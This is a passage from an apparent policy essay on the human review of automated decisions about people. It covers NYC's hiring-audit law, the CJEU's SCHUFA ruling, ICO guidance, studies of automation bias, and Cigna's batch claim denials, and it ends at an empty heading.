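A system that profiles people is always high-risk, however little it influences a decision. The lender's credit score can't qualify for the exemption, because estimating whether a named person will repay is profiling. A supplier can't get the exemption by arguing that the score is "only advisory", although it could make that argument under Colorado's test.

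Suppliers judge their own systems first, though they must document their reasoning before putting a system on the market and show it to the authorities on request. They judge a system by its intended purpose, while Colorado looks at how the business uses it. Suppose a supplier sells a tool that "prepares" job applications by grouping them, and an employer reads only the first group. The tool's influence comes from the employer's habit, which the supplier may not know about.

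Canada's federal government took a simpler approach. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments, covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker, so a system is still covered if an official signs off on its output. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels of impact, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The broad scope is workable because minor advisory tools carry only light duties. The directive doesn't cover private lenders, and a legislature that extended the same wording to every business would regulate many harmless tools.

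### When employers judge the influence themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a legal duty depends on a company's own account of how it uses a score. The law requires employers that use certain hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify candidates. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three uses of a tool's score, ranking or other simplified output:

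1. relying on it alone, with no other factors considered;
2. giving it more weight than any other criterion;
3. using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

While the city was drafting the rule, the research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the definition was narrower than the council had intended. Two employers can buy identical software and show applicants the same job advert, but have different duties because one says the score counts most and the other says it counts equally with the interview.

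*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and Data & Society, examined what employers did in the law's first months. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

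They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%. The shares were similar among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, with 14 posting audits and 12 posting notices.

The researchers explain why nobody can conclude that some 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted the documents where the students didn't find them. Only the employer knows whether the law applies to it, so the researchers could count the employers that complied but not how many were required to. They call this condition "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether missing documents are a breach or lawful.

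Of the 391 employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers had no power to check this, and the replies are too few to represent the other employers. Some employers that didn't reply had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the city's rule also covers a tool that counts for more than any other criterion.

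Apart from the definition, the risk of lawsuits gave employers a reason to stay silent. An audit that reveals unequal selection rates can help someone sue for discrimination, and the city's fines, at up to $1,500 per violation per day, may look cheap by comparison. The published audits fit this explanation. Most report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection or scoring rate by that of the highest group, and in US practice a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. A clearer scope would therefore probably have produced more audits, but it would not have removed the motive to hide bad ones.

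The figures come from the law's first autumn and mainly from employers that hire graduates, so they may not describe later practice or other kinds of work. Public audits remained scarce, though. Gerchick et al. (2025) tried to collect all those available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports.

The city was better placed than the students to question employers, but it seldom did so well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, who examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached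 the department. The department has since agreed to strengthen enforcement, including through interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. These should help it determine whether the law applies, because it can't learn from a website how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

*Null Compliance* proposes changing the law to cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could determine whether a system is covered by looking at the software. However, employers who barely glance at a score would also need an audit, and vendors might replace scores with written summaries that influence recruiters just as strongly.

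### One factor among ten

A company can also mislead while telling the truth about a score's weight. Suppose the lender's clerk judges each application on ten factors, each worth up to ten points, and lends if the total is at least 95. Nine factors are basic checks, such as proof of identity and a working bank account, which earn ten points for a pass and none for a failure. The tenth is the system's score.

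Of the day's 1,000 applicants, 960 pass all nine checks and have 90 points. Each of them gets the loan if the system awards at least five more points and is refused otherwise. The other 40 fail at least one check and can't reach the required 95 whatever their score. The system's score makes up one tenth of the total, no more than any other factor, but it decides 96% of the cases because almost all applicants pass the nine checks.

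The table applies the five wordings to this arrangement and to two of the earlier test cases, as if each law covered the lender.

| Wording | Bulk sign-off | Careful agreement | One factor among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, read literally | Arguable: a person releases each batch | Not covered | Arguable: a person adds up the points |
| Substantially replace (California) | Covered | Not covered | Covered, if the clerk only adds up the points |
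| Substantially assist (New York City) | Covered: the lender considers nothing else | Depends on the weight the clerk gives the recommendation | Probably not covered |
| Materially influence (Colorado) | Covered | Covered if the recommendation affects the outcome | Covered |
| Assist (Canada) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

New York's wording handles the ten-factor case worst because it compares weights. A regulator could argue under the rule's third limb that the score overrules nine favourable findings. The lender would answer that it reaches no conclusion until it has added up all ten factors, so there is nothing to overrule. Colorado's wording avoids this dispute because it depends on the score's effect on the outcome, which someone can check by changing the score and seeing whether the decision changes.

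Colorado's rule is harder to apply when a clerk reviews a file carefully and agrees with the machine's recommendation. The output arguably had no effect on the outcome if the clerk saw that the applicant couldn't afford the loan and would have refused it without any recommendation, but it did have an effect if it tipped a close case. The file contains the same refusal and signature either way, and the clerk may not know whether the recommendation changed the decision.

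## Which step counts as the decision

To judge how well a clerk reviewed a decision, or how much a machine influenced it, one must first settle which step counts as the decision. Suppose a lender buys credit scores from an outside agency. The agency's computer gives an applicant a score of 480, and a clerk at the lender reads the file and refuses the loan. A person took part in the decision if the decision was the refusal, but not if it was the score.

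The GDPR does not define "decision". *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) starts from the legal scholar Bygrave's view that deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards them. Bygrave contrasts this with steps that only prepare or support a decision. A credit score fits both descriptions, since it is an opinion about whether someone will repay and it also helps a lender decide whether to lend.

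Davis and Schwemer favoured a broad reading, under which a recommendation that leads to a particular result for someone would count as a decision. They also set out the objection that, if every recommendation is a decision, the word "solely" excludes almost nothing, because a person who gets involved afterwards can never take the process outside the Article.

### The SCHUFA case

Later that year the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to choose which step counted as the decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

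SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU judgment usually known as *SCHUFA*, a lender had refused a loan to a woman called OQ after receiving negative information about her from the company. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

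The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. If only the lender made the decision, as SCHUFA argued, SCHUFA didn't have to give OQ this information. The lender might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had built the score. The CJEU saw a gap in protection and a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as a preparatory act.

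The court split Article 22 into three conditions and found that the scoring met all of them:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. **It must be based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's automated scoring was profiling, so it met this condition.
3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases.

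A credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The court's wording makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its score. Suppose it sells the same score of 480 to two banks. One refuses everybody below 500, and the other gives the score little weight. The agency has then made an automated decision for the first bank and probably not for the second, although its computer did the same thing both times. The agency may not know how each bank uses the score. It could ask its customers to promise not to rely heavily on it, but they could sign the promise and do so anyway.

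The court didn't have to decide how much reliance on the score counts as "strongly." "Almost all cases" is a frequency and, like an override rate, doesn't show whether a bank studies each low-scoring file or follows the score blindly.

It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies to a lender that calculates its own scores. The court's concern about circumvention arose from a situation with three parties, and a lender with its own model has the information that OQ's bank lacked. The broad meaning of "decision" would still fit an in-house score, but the holding covers only scores that a credit agency passes on. A lender might therefore change its legal position by taking over the agency's software, even if every applicant got the same score and answer as before.

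### Was SCHUFA about token reviewers?

Chiodo and colleagues describe the bank as the human in the loop, which merely passed on SCHUFA's score as its own verdict. They read the court as holding that this arrangement is "trivial monitoring", their term for a set-up in which a person can stop the machine but not otherwise affect the result. They conclude that SCHUFA violated Article 22 and could have avoided this by having its system put questions to the bank during the calculation.

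The judgment gives this reading some support. The court worried about circumvention and about whether the bank had effectively let the score decide the outcome. But it considered the bank's reliance on the score only when it asked whether the score had a significant effect. It found that SCHUFA's own scoring met the "solely automated" condition before any bank employee was involved, and it never examined what the employees did with a file. European regulators had in any case rejected token reviewers in their 2018 guidelines.

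The CJEU also did not find a violation. Once the score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies, such as authorisation by national law. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring qualified as such authorisation, and the CJEU left that court to decide.

Under the court's reasoning in SCHUFA, a lender that hires a diligent clerk makes the refusal a human decision, but the score may still be an automated one if the clerk gives it a determining role. The applicant would then face two decisions by two companies, and would have to ask the agency about the score and the lender about the refusal. If SCHUFA were a ruling on token reviewers, hiring the clerk would solve the problem.

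The remedy Chiodo and colleagues propose could still work, though for a different reason. If a person's answers really changed the score, the scoring would no longer be solely automated. The holding would also not cover the score if the bank gave it less weight, however good or bad the bank's review was otherwise.

### Rulings since SCHUFA

The CJEU ruled on credit scoring again in February 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, as the agency in OQ's case did, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

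An Austrian ruling of May 2025 went against a credit agency that had poorly explained its automated decision-making. The ruling fits the same pattern because the agency would have had no decisions of its own to explain if it had merely prepared those of other companies.

Within weeks of the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied its reasoning outside credit scoring. The public employment service had developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, and its counsellors were supposed to make the final decision. The court held that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined how the counsellors classified people, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether it did.

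### When a system chooses who reaches a person

In SCHUFA every applicant at least reached the bank. Many processes use software to decide who gets that far. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify five complications that arise when a process has several stages:

- Human input may be adequate in general and still miss a subset of people, whose cases the system handles alone.
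- It may be unclear which stage contains the decision.
- A stage may be significant because of what it could do to a person, or only because of what it actually did.
- An early automated stage may rule out certain results before a person sees the case.
- Attention to the final step may distract from the importance of the earlier ones.

The fourth complication can arise even if the clerk reads every file. Suppose the lender's system first assigns each applicant to a "standard" or a "high-cost" group, then shows the clerk only the loans available to that group. The clerk can study a high-cost applicant's file for an hour and choose freely between lending and refusing, but cannot offer the cheaper loan. A regulator who looks only at the last step will find a well-informed person with real discretion, even though the system alone decided what the applicant would pay.

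In a 2022 review of the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt considers the focus on the final decision perhaps the most significant of the five problems, because earlier automated steps shape the choices that the person making the final decision sees. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators will find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent across many realistic cases. SCHUFA partly supports their doubt, because it settled where the decision lies for only one arrangement, and its "draws strongly" test will need fresh evidence each time.

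### The early filter, group by group

The lender's early filter shows how much depends on which step counts as the decision. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off so that the system drops 700 of the day's 1,000 applicants and the clerk carefully reads the other 300 files. At ten minutes a file, this takes 50 hours, compared with nearly 167 for all 1,000. The clerk lends to 180 people and refuses 120.

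No one read the files of 700 of the 820 people (85%) the lender turned down. The lender can still truthfully advertise that "no loan is made without human review", because a person read the file of everyone who got a loan.

The table shows how the same day's work looks under five ways of placing the decision.

| Where the decision lies | The 700 dropped by the system | The 300 read by the clerk |
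|---|---|---|
| In the lending process as a whole | Human involvement | Human involvement |
| Only in the clerk's verdict | No decision at all | Human involvement |
| In each applicant's final result | Solely automated | Human involvement |
| In each stage, judged by its actual effect | Solely automated | Human involvement, since passing the filter cost them nothing |
| In each stage, judged by its possible effect | Solely automated | Solely automated at the filter, human afterwards |

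The first two rows suit the lender best and are the hardest to defend. Article 22 gives its right to each person, so carefully reviewing one applicant's case does not satisfy it for another. The second row is worse because it counts the filter as preparation, which leaves 700 refused people with no decision to contest. A GDPR recital lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what the Article covers, so on any reading consistent with that example, the process is solely automated for the 700.

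For the 300, which step counts as the decision depends on why we are asking. The clerk's verdicts are human decisions, provided that the clerk doesn't simply follow the score. Whether the filter was also a significant automated decision about these applicants depends on Binns and Veale's third complication. In its draft guidance on a related problem, the ICO says that an organisation should give everyone the safeguards if it can't confidently separate the people who will feel a significant effect from those who won't.

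The lender can separate the two groups only after the filter has run. But Inside Privacy notes that under the draft an organisation must tell people about its automated decision-making when it first collects their information. Nobody knows at that point who will fail, so in practice the lender would have to inform all 1,000.

The lender might try to avoid issuing refusals. Its system could rank the 1,000 applicants, and the clerk could read from the top until the 50 hours ran out. The other 700 applications would lapse after 30 days without anyone rejecting them. The same people would go without loans for the same reason, but the records would contain no automated refusal. A test that counts only formal refusals would miss these applicants unless it also treated the ranking as a decision.

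### The ICO's definition and its exception for fixed rules

The ICO's draft is broad enough to cover the ranking. It defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. The conclusion doesn't have to be the last step. A low rank is a conclusion, and it influences which files the clerk opens.

A system makes no decision of its own, though, if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, as with the right-to-work question in hiring. The draft's example is a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept and lets its software reject the rest. Under the draft, a lettings platform does make a decision when its system analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings, payments and behaviour and then allows or blocks the lease.

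Suppose a manager at the lender rules that nobody with a score below 540 gets a loan. A person has set the rule, and the software that compares a score of 480 with 540 evaluates nothing. If that comparison were the only step that mattered, the lender could refuse 700 people a day and none of the refusals would count as automated decisions.

The exception shouldn't cover this case, because the model had to evaluate the applicant to arrive at 480. The score is a conclusion that influences what happens next, so it meets the ICO's definition before the manager's rule is applied. The manager's choice of 540 doesn't count as involvement in the individual refusals either, since the draft excludes system design.

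One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the manager could work out by hand, from the rule and the application form, whom the rule excludes. The manager can easily do this for payment cards but cannot do it for the score without running the model, so in that case the judgement comes from the model rather than the manager.

This check doesn't settle every case. Suppose the lender finds that its model gives low scores to tenants who have moved house three times in two years. The manager then drops the score and writes a rule refusing all such tenants. Anyone can apply the rule by hand, and a person set it in advance, so the lender has a good argument that the exception applies. Yet if the rule excludes 600 of the 700 people the score excluded, most of them are no better off.

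There is some case for treating the written rule more leniently, because the manager can read it, a regulator can ask the manager to defend it, and an applicant can understand it. But a tenant who moved three times because of army postings still has nobody to explain this to. The ICO contrasts evaluating someone with applying a "simple rule", and a rule about moving house could arguably be either, since it is simple to apply but is used to predict whether a person will repay. The EU's definition of profiling seems stricter, because it covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, regardless of who wrote the formula. Hildebrandt warned that AI laws would have a similar gap if they defined AI so narrowly that they excluded systems following fixed rules.

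### Early screening in recruitment

Employers already run processes much like the early filter. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the employers who spoke to the ICO most often used automation to filter candidates at an early stage. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) adds that automation also brought the greatest benefits at that stage. The first stage has the most candidates, so automating it saves the most reading.

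Because many of these tools were probably making solely automated decisions, the ICO concluded that employers owed candidates more safeguards than they appeared to have in place. An employer who thinks of "the decision" as the job offer can easily miss this, because a manager interviews everyone who gets an offer.

The public may worry too little about early filtering. In the ICO's research, people were generally comfortable with automated tools that filter CVs and warier of those that profile candidates through online behavioural assessments. But rejection by a CV filter ends a candidate's application, as failing a behavioural test does.

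The ICO also told employers that any meaningful human involvement they include must be applied consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. The manager in its case study broke this rule by studying the green candidates and only glancing at the red ones. This uneven review is a clear example of Binns and Veale's first complication.

An employer could respond by redrawing the stages, calling the sorting into colours "stage one", which software does for everyone, and the reading of the greens "stage two", which a person does for everyone. Each stage would then be consistent, with no change in who reads what. Under the ICO's broad definition, the rejected candidates would still be entitled to the safeguards, because stage one would openly consist of automated decisions. They would not be entitled to them under a definition that recognised only the final hiring decision.

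Regulators elsewhere in Europe will soon have to look at such processes. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reported on 3 December 2026 that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

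## What counts as a real review

Once a regulator has settled which step is the decision, it can ask whether the person at that step reviewed the case. A person has reviewed a case if they have looked at the facts, formed their own judgement about the right outcome, and would act on that judgement even if the system had recommended something else.

Organisations often accept a clerk's presence, sign-off or agreement in place of a real review. But a clerk can be on duty when the system issues its refusals, press the button that releases them, or give the same answer as the system, all without forming a judgement. Suppose the system refuses an applicant over a £4,000 debt, and a bank statement in the file shows that the applicant repaid it in March. A clerk could notice the error only by reading the file.

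Agreement between a reviewer and the system is easy to misread, because it shows only how their answers compare. A reviewer can rely on the system and still conduct a real review. A doctor who relies on a blood test still makes the diagnosis, provided the doctor would question a result that didn't fit the patient, and a clerk can give weight to a credit score in the same way. A clerk who reads the whole file and misjudges it has still reviewed it, though badly.

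### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

The legal tests list qualities a reviewer should have. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start instead from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions. Each clerk in the table lacks only one of them.

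| Condition | What it requires | A clerk who lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can really change the result or its effects | Reads every file with care, but the software discards the clerk's verdict |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the case, the system and the options | Can overturn any refusal, but sees only a name and a score |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | Has the file and the authority, but is too exhausted to act on what it contains |
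| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do the job properly | Sees that a refusal is wrong, but approves it to get home early |

The paper's examples include a stop button that doesn't work and a job monitoring self-driving vehicles that is so dull any normal person's mind would wander. The example for the fourth condition is a racist overseer of a university admissions system who deliberately overturns the high rankings of people of colour. This overseer has power, knowledge and self-control, and changes many results.

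The racist overseer also shows that a person can review applications without providing effective oversight. This person forms a view of each application and acts on it, which is a real review, but the resulting human decision is discriminatory. A law that requires only that a person take part will allow that decision, so the applicant also needs discrimination law.

Epistemic access is the most useful of the four conditions for spotting sham reviews, because a clerk can learn about an applicant only by opening that applicant's file. Its weakness is the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because some settings demand more knowledge than others. They don't say how much is enough in any setting. A lender could therefore argue that a one-line summary is sufficient for a small loan, and sometimes the lender would be right.

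### Judging with the system or through it

A clerk who knows the file well may still see it as the system does. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two ways people think alongside a machine. In the first, which they call complementary, the person could in principle reach the same judgement by independent means. Their example is a judge who weighs a reoffending score together with legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. In the second, which they call hybrid, the person's judgement could not have the same content without the system.

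Baum and Laux's hybrid example is a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the system's predictions have reshaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can override an alert, but even then relies on a sense of risk that came partly from the system. Baum and Laux call this arrangement precarious because effective oversight needs an assessment at least partly independent of the system.

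Reviewers who have long used the same system can probably catch some errors. After three years with a model, a lender's clerk will notice when a score looks out of line with similar files, perhaps because someone entered the wrong income. The clerk is much less likely to notice that the model has always scored self-employed applicants too low, because those applicants now look risky to the clerk too.

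Experience won't necessarily correct this. The lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it refuses most self-employed applicants, neither the clerk's experience nor the model's data will show that many of them would have repaid.

Baum and Laux acknowledge that the distinction is one of degree. Their test is whether the clerk could have reached the same judgement independently, which leaves a gap in lending. A clerk who sees "480, refuse" at the top of the screen before reading the file could have done so, but may not have. Sterz and colleagues describe how such a figure acts as an anchor and makes people notice the facts that fit it. To find out whether the clerk judges independently, the lender would have to hide the score for a while and compare the clerk's decisions with and without it.

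An independent clerk can still be wrong but is less likely to make the same mistakes as the system, and a second opinion is worth little without that difference.

### How often people follow bad advice

Researchers were studying automation bias long before current AI systems existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that people in aviation and monitoring work overlooked problems the automation failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The score didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

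*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which 528 people completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Each participant worked without AI, with a neutral simulated AI, and with one that favoured either white or non-white men, moderately in one task and severely in another. Without AI or with the neutral one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. Some participants were influenced by the recommendations even though they had a low opinion of them.

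The researchers had matched the candidates' work histories for quality, so the 90% figure doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate to follow the AI. It may reveal a worse problem for the review of individual files, because each choice was defensible on its own and the discrimination appeared only when the researchers added the choices up. A clerk who judges one application at a time may never be able to see it.

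In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A lender's clerks might similarly spot a mistyped income but miss a debt that the system has put in the wrong legal category.

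Half of the participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This small extra task made them accept more wrong figures but also reject fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer (68%, against 66% without the task). For an applicant the system has wrongly refused, though, the missed errors matter more than overall accuracy. A lender creates the same imbalance if it requires its clerk to give a written justification for overturning a refusal but not for upholding one.

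Two studies give reason to doubt that people always defer to advice. One of them, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice in just 9% of trials, and both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The 9% doesn't contradict the 90% from the hiring experiment, because the two figures measure different things.

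The other study is the closest to the lender's situation. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. An earlier summary of the project by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's in-house policy design team, said that the overseers had "largely ignored AI advice", so their equal treatment of the two AIs need not mean blind deference. They had formed their own judgements, which were also biased.

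Experts may resist automation bias better than the headline figures suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine relied on online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies that didn't find the bias tested experts on work that fitted their jobs. This gives a lender some reason to trust a trained clerk. But the lender's clerk has a queue of 200 files, while a study participant has only a few cases and knows that researchers are watching.

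Some remedies have evidence behind them:

- **Judging first.** *Trusting the Tool* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that people rely less on an AI if they must decide before they see its recommendation.
- **Sceptical reviewers.** Participants in Beck and colleagues' study who had a less favourable view of AI missed fewer of its errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall.
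- **Prior reflection.** In the hiring experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job by 13%.

Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants and found no meaningful effect, though the bonus may have been too small. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

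Judging first is the most promising remedy for the lender, because it also lets the clerk form a view that the score hasn't influenced. But it takes the most time. The clerk has to read every file before seeing the recommendation, which brings back the 33 hours of work a day that the lender hoped to save.

### Flags and written reasons

A less demanding option is to direct the clerk's attention to the doubtful cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs, using consumer credit as one example. Under "selective abstention", the system withholds predictions that are too uncertain, and the clerk decides those cases alone. Under "selective friction", the clerk sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

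Both designs need a measure of uncertainty. The paper uses Shannon entropy. If *p* is the model's estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay, the entropy is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p*, the applicant's estimated chance of repaying, is 50%. The lender picks a threshold and intervenes when entropy exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would flag every applicant whose *p* is between about 32% and 68%.

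Abstention forces the clerk to judge the uncertain cases independently, but in the rest the clerk may still accept the model's output without checking it. Abstention can also be unfair, because models tend to be less certain about groups with thin or patchy credit records, so their members would wait longer and depend more on which clerk they got. Sargeant and colleagues think flags are the safer choice under UK discrimination law, though they leave open whether flags improve decisions.

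A clerk who sees the flags and still agrees with the system every time may be reviewing the cases properly. Sargeant and colleagues write that persistent agreement despite the flag "is consistent with rubber-stamping", and they are right not to put it more strongly, because a flag means that the model is unsure, not that it is wrong. Suppose 60 of the day's 200 refusals carry a flag, and the model gives each of these applicants a 40% chance of repaying. If its estimates are accurate, about 36 of the 60 would default, so a careful clerk who found nothing new in the files would be right to uphold all 60 refusals.

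The files should sometimes contain something new, such as a recent pay rise, and 24 of the 60 would have repaid. So agreeing with every flagged refusal for one day is no cause for concern, but a clerk who does so for a year probably isn't looking. Even then, the lender would have to check that its files contain information the model hasn't already used. If they don't, reading them is pointless, and the fault lies with the design of the review.

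Disagreement isn't proof of review either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in 2023 that most overrides were no better than random. Sargeant and colleagues cite this as evidence about lenders, but the study was of judges setting bail, so it may not carry over to credit.

They recommend that organisations log the uncertainty, the flag, and whether and why the person agreed. They think requiring reasons for both agreement and disagreement is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, though they say it needs more study. Requiring both matters because, as Sterz and colleagues warn, people who must file a report after overriding a system may leave its errors alone. This fits what happened when Beck and colleagues made disagreement more work. But a clerk can still paste the same reason, such as "insufficient income", into 200 cases, so a reason is better evidence of a real review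 if it mentions something specific to the applicant that the system's output didn't supply.

### Cigna's claim denials

Cigna, a large American health insurer, became the best-known example of very fast sign-off in March 2023. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours in total, compared with about 50,000 hours if the doctors had spent ten minutes on each request.

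Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

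The economics resemble the lender's. Processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. PxDx let it deny them at little cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

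Cigna said the reporting was full of errors. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology that doesn't use algorithms or AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It said the checks take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

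Cigna's point about simple technology is reasonable when a rule settles the matter, because a doctor then has nothing to judge. But the question here was whether a test was medically necessary for a particular patient, and a list of codes can get that wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test in a letter signed by a medical director who had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

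Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency. This denial gave a reason specific to the patient, so it looks more like a review than the first denial did. But the reason was poor, since he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An independent reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

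Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that on 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He pointed to Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one may matter less than it seems, because a doctor who signs without looking has not evaluated the need for care, however the list was produced.

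The case is still far from a verdict. Two of the six original plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent other patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

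State legislatures have written stricter rules. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let software deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

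Arizona's wording comes close to defining review as forming one's own judgement. It also rules out batch approval more clearly than requiring a doctor to "make" the decision, because an insurer might claim that a signature meets that requirement. Someone still has to find out what the doctor did before signing.

### The same record from different work

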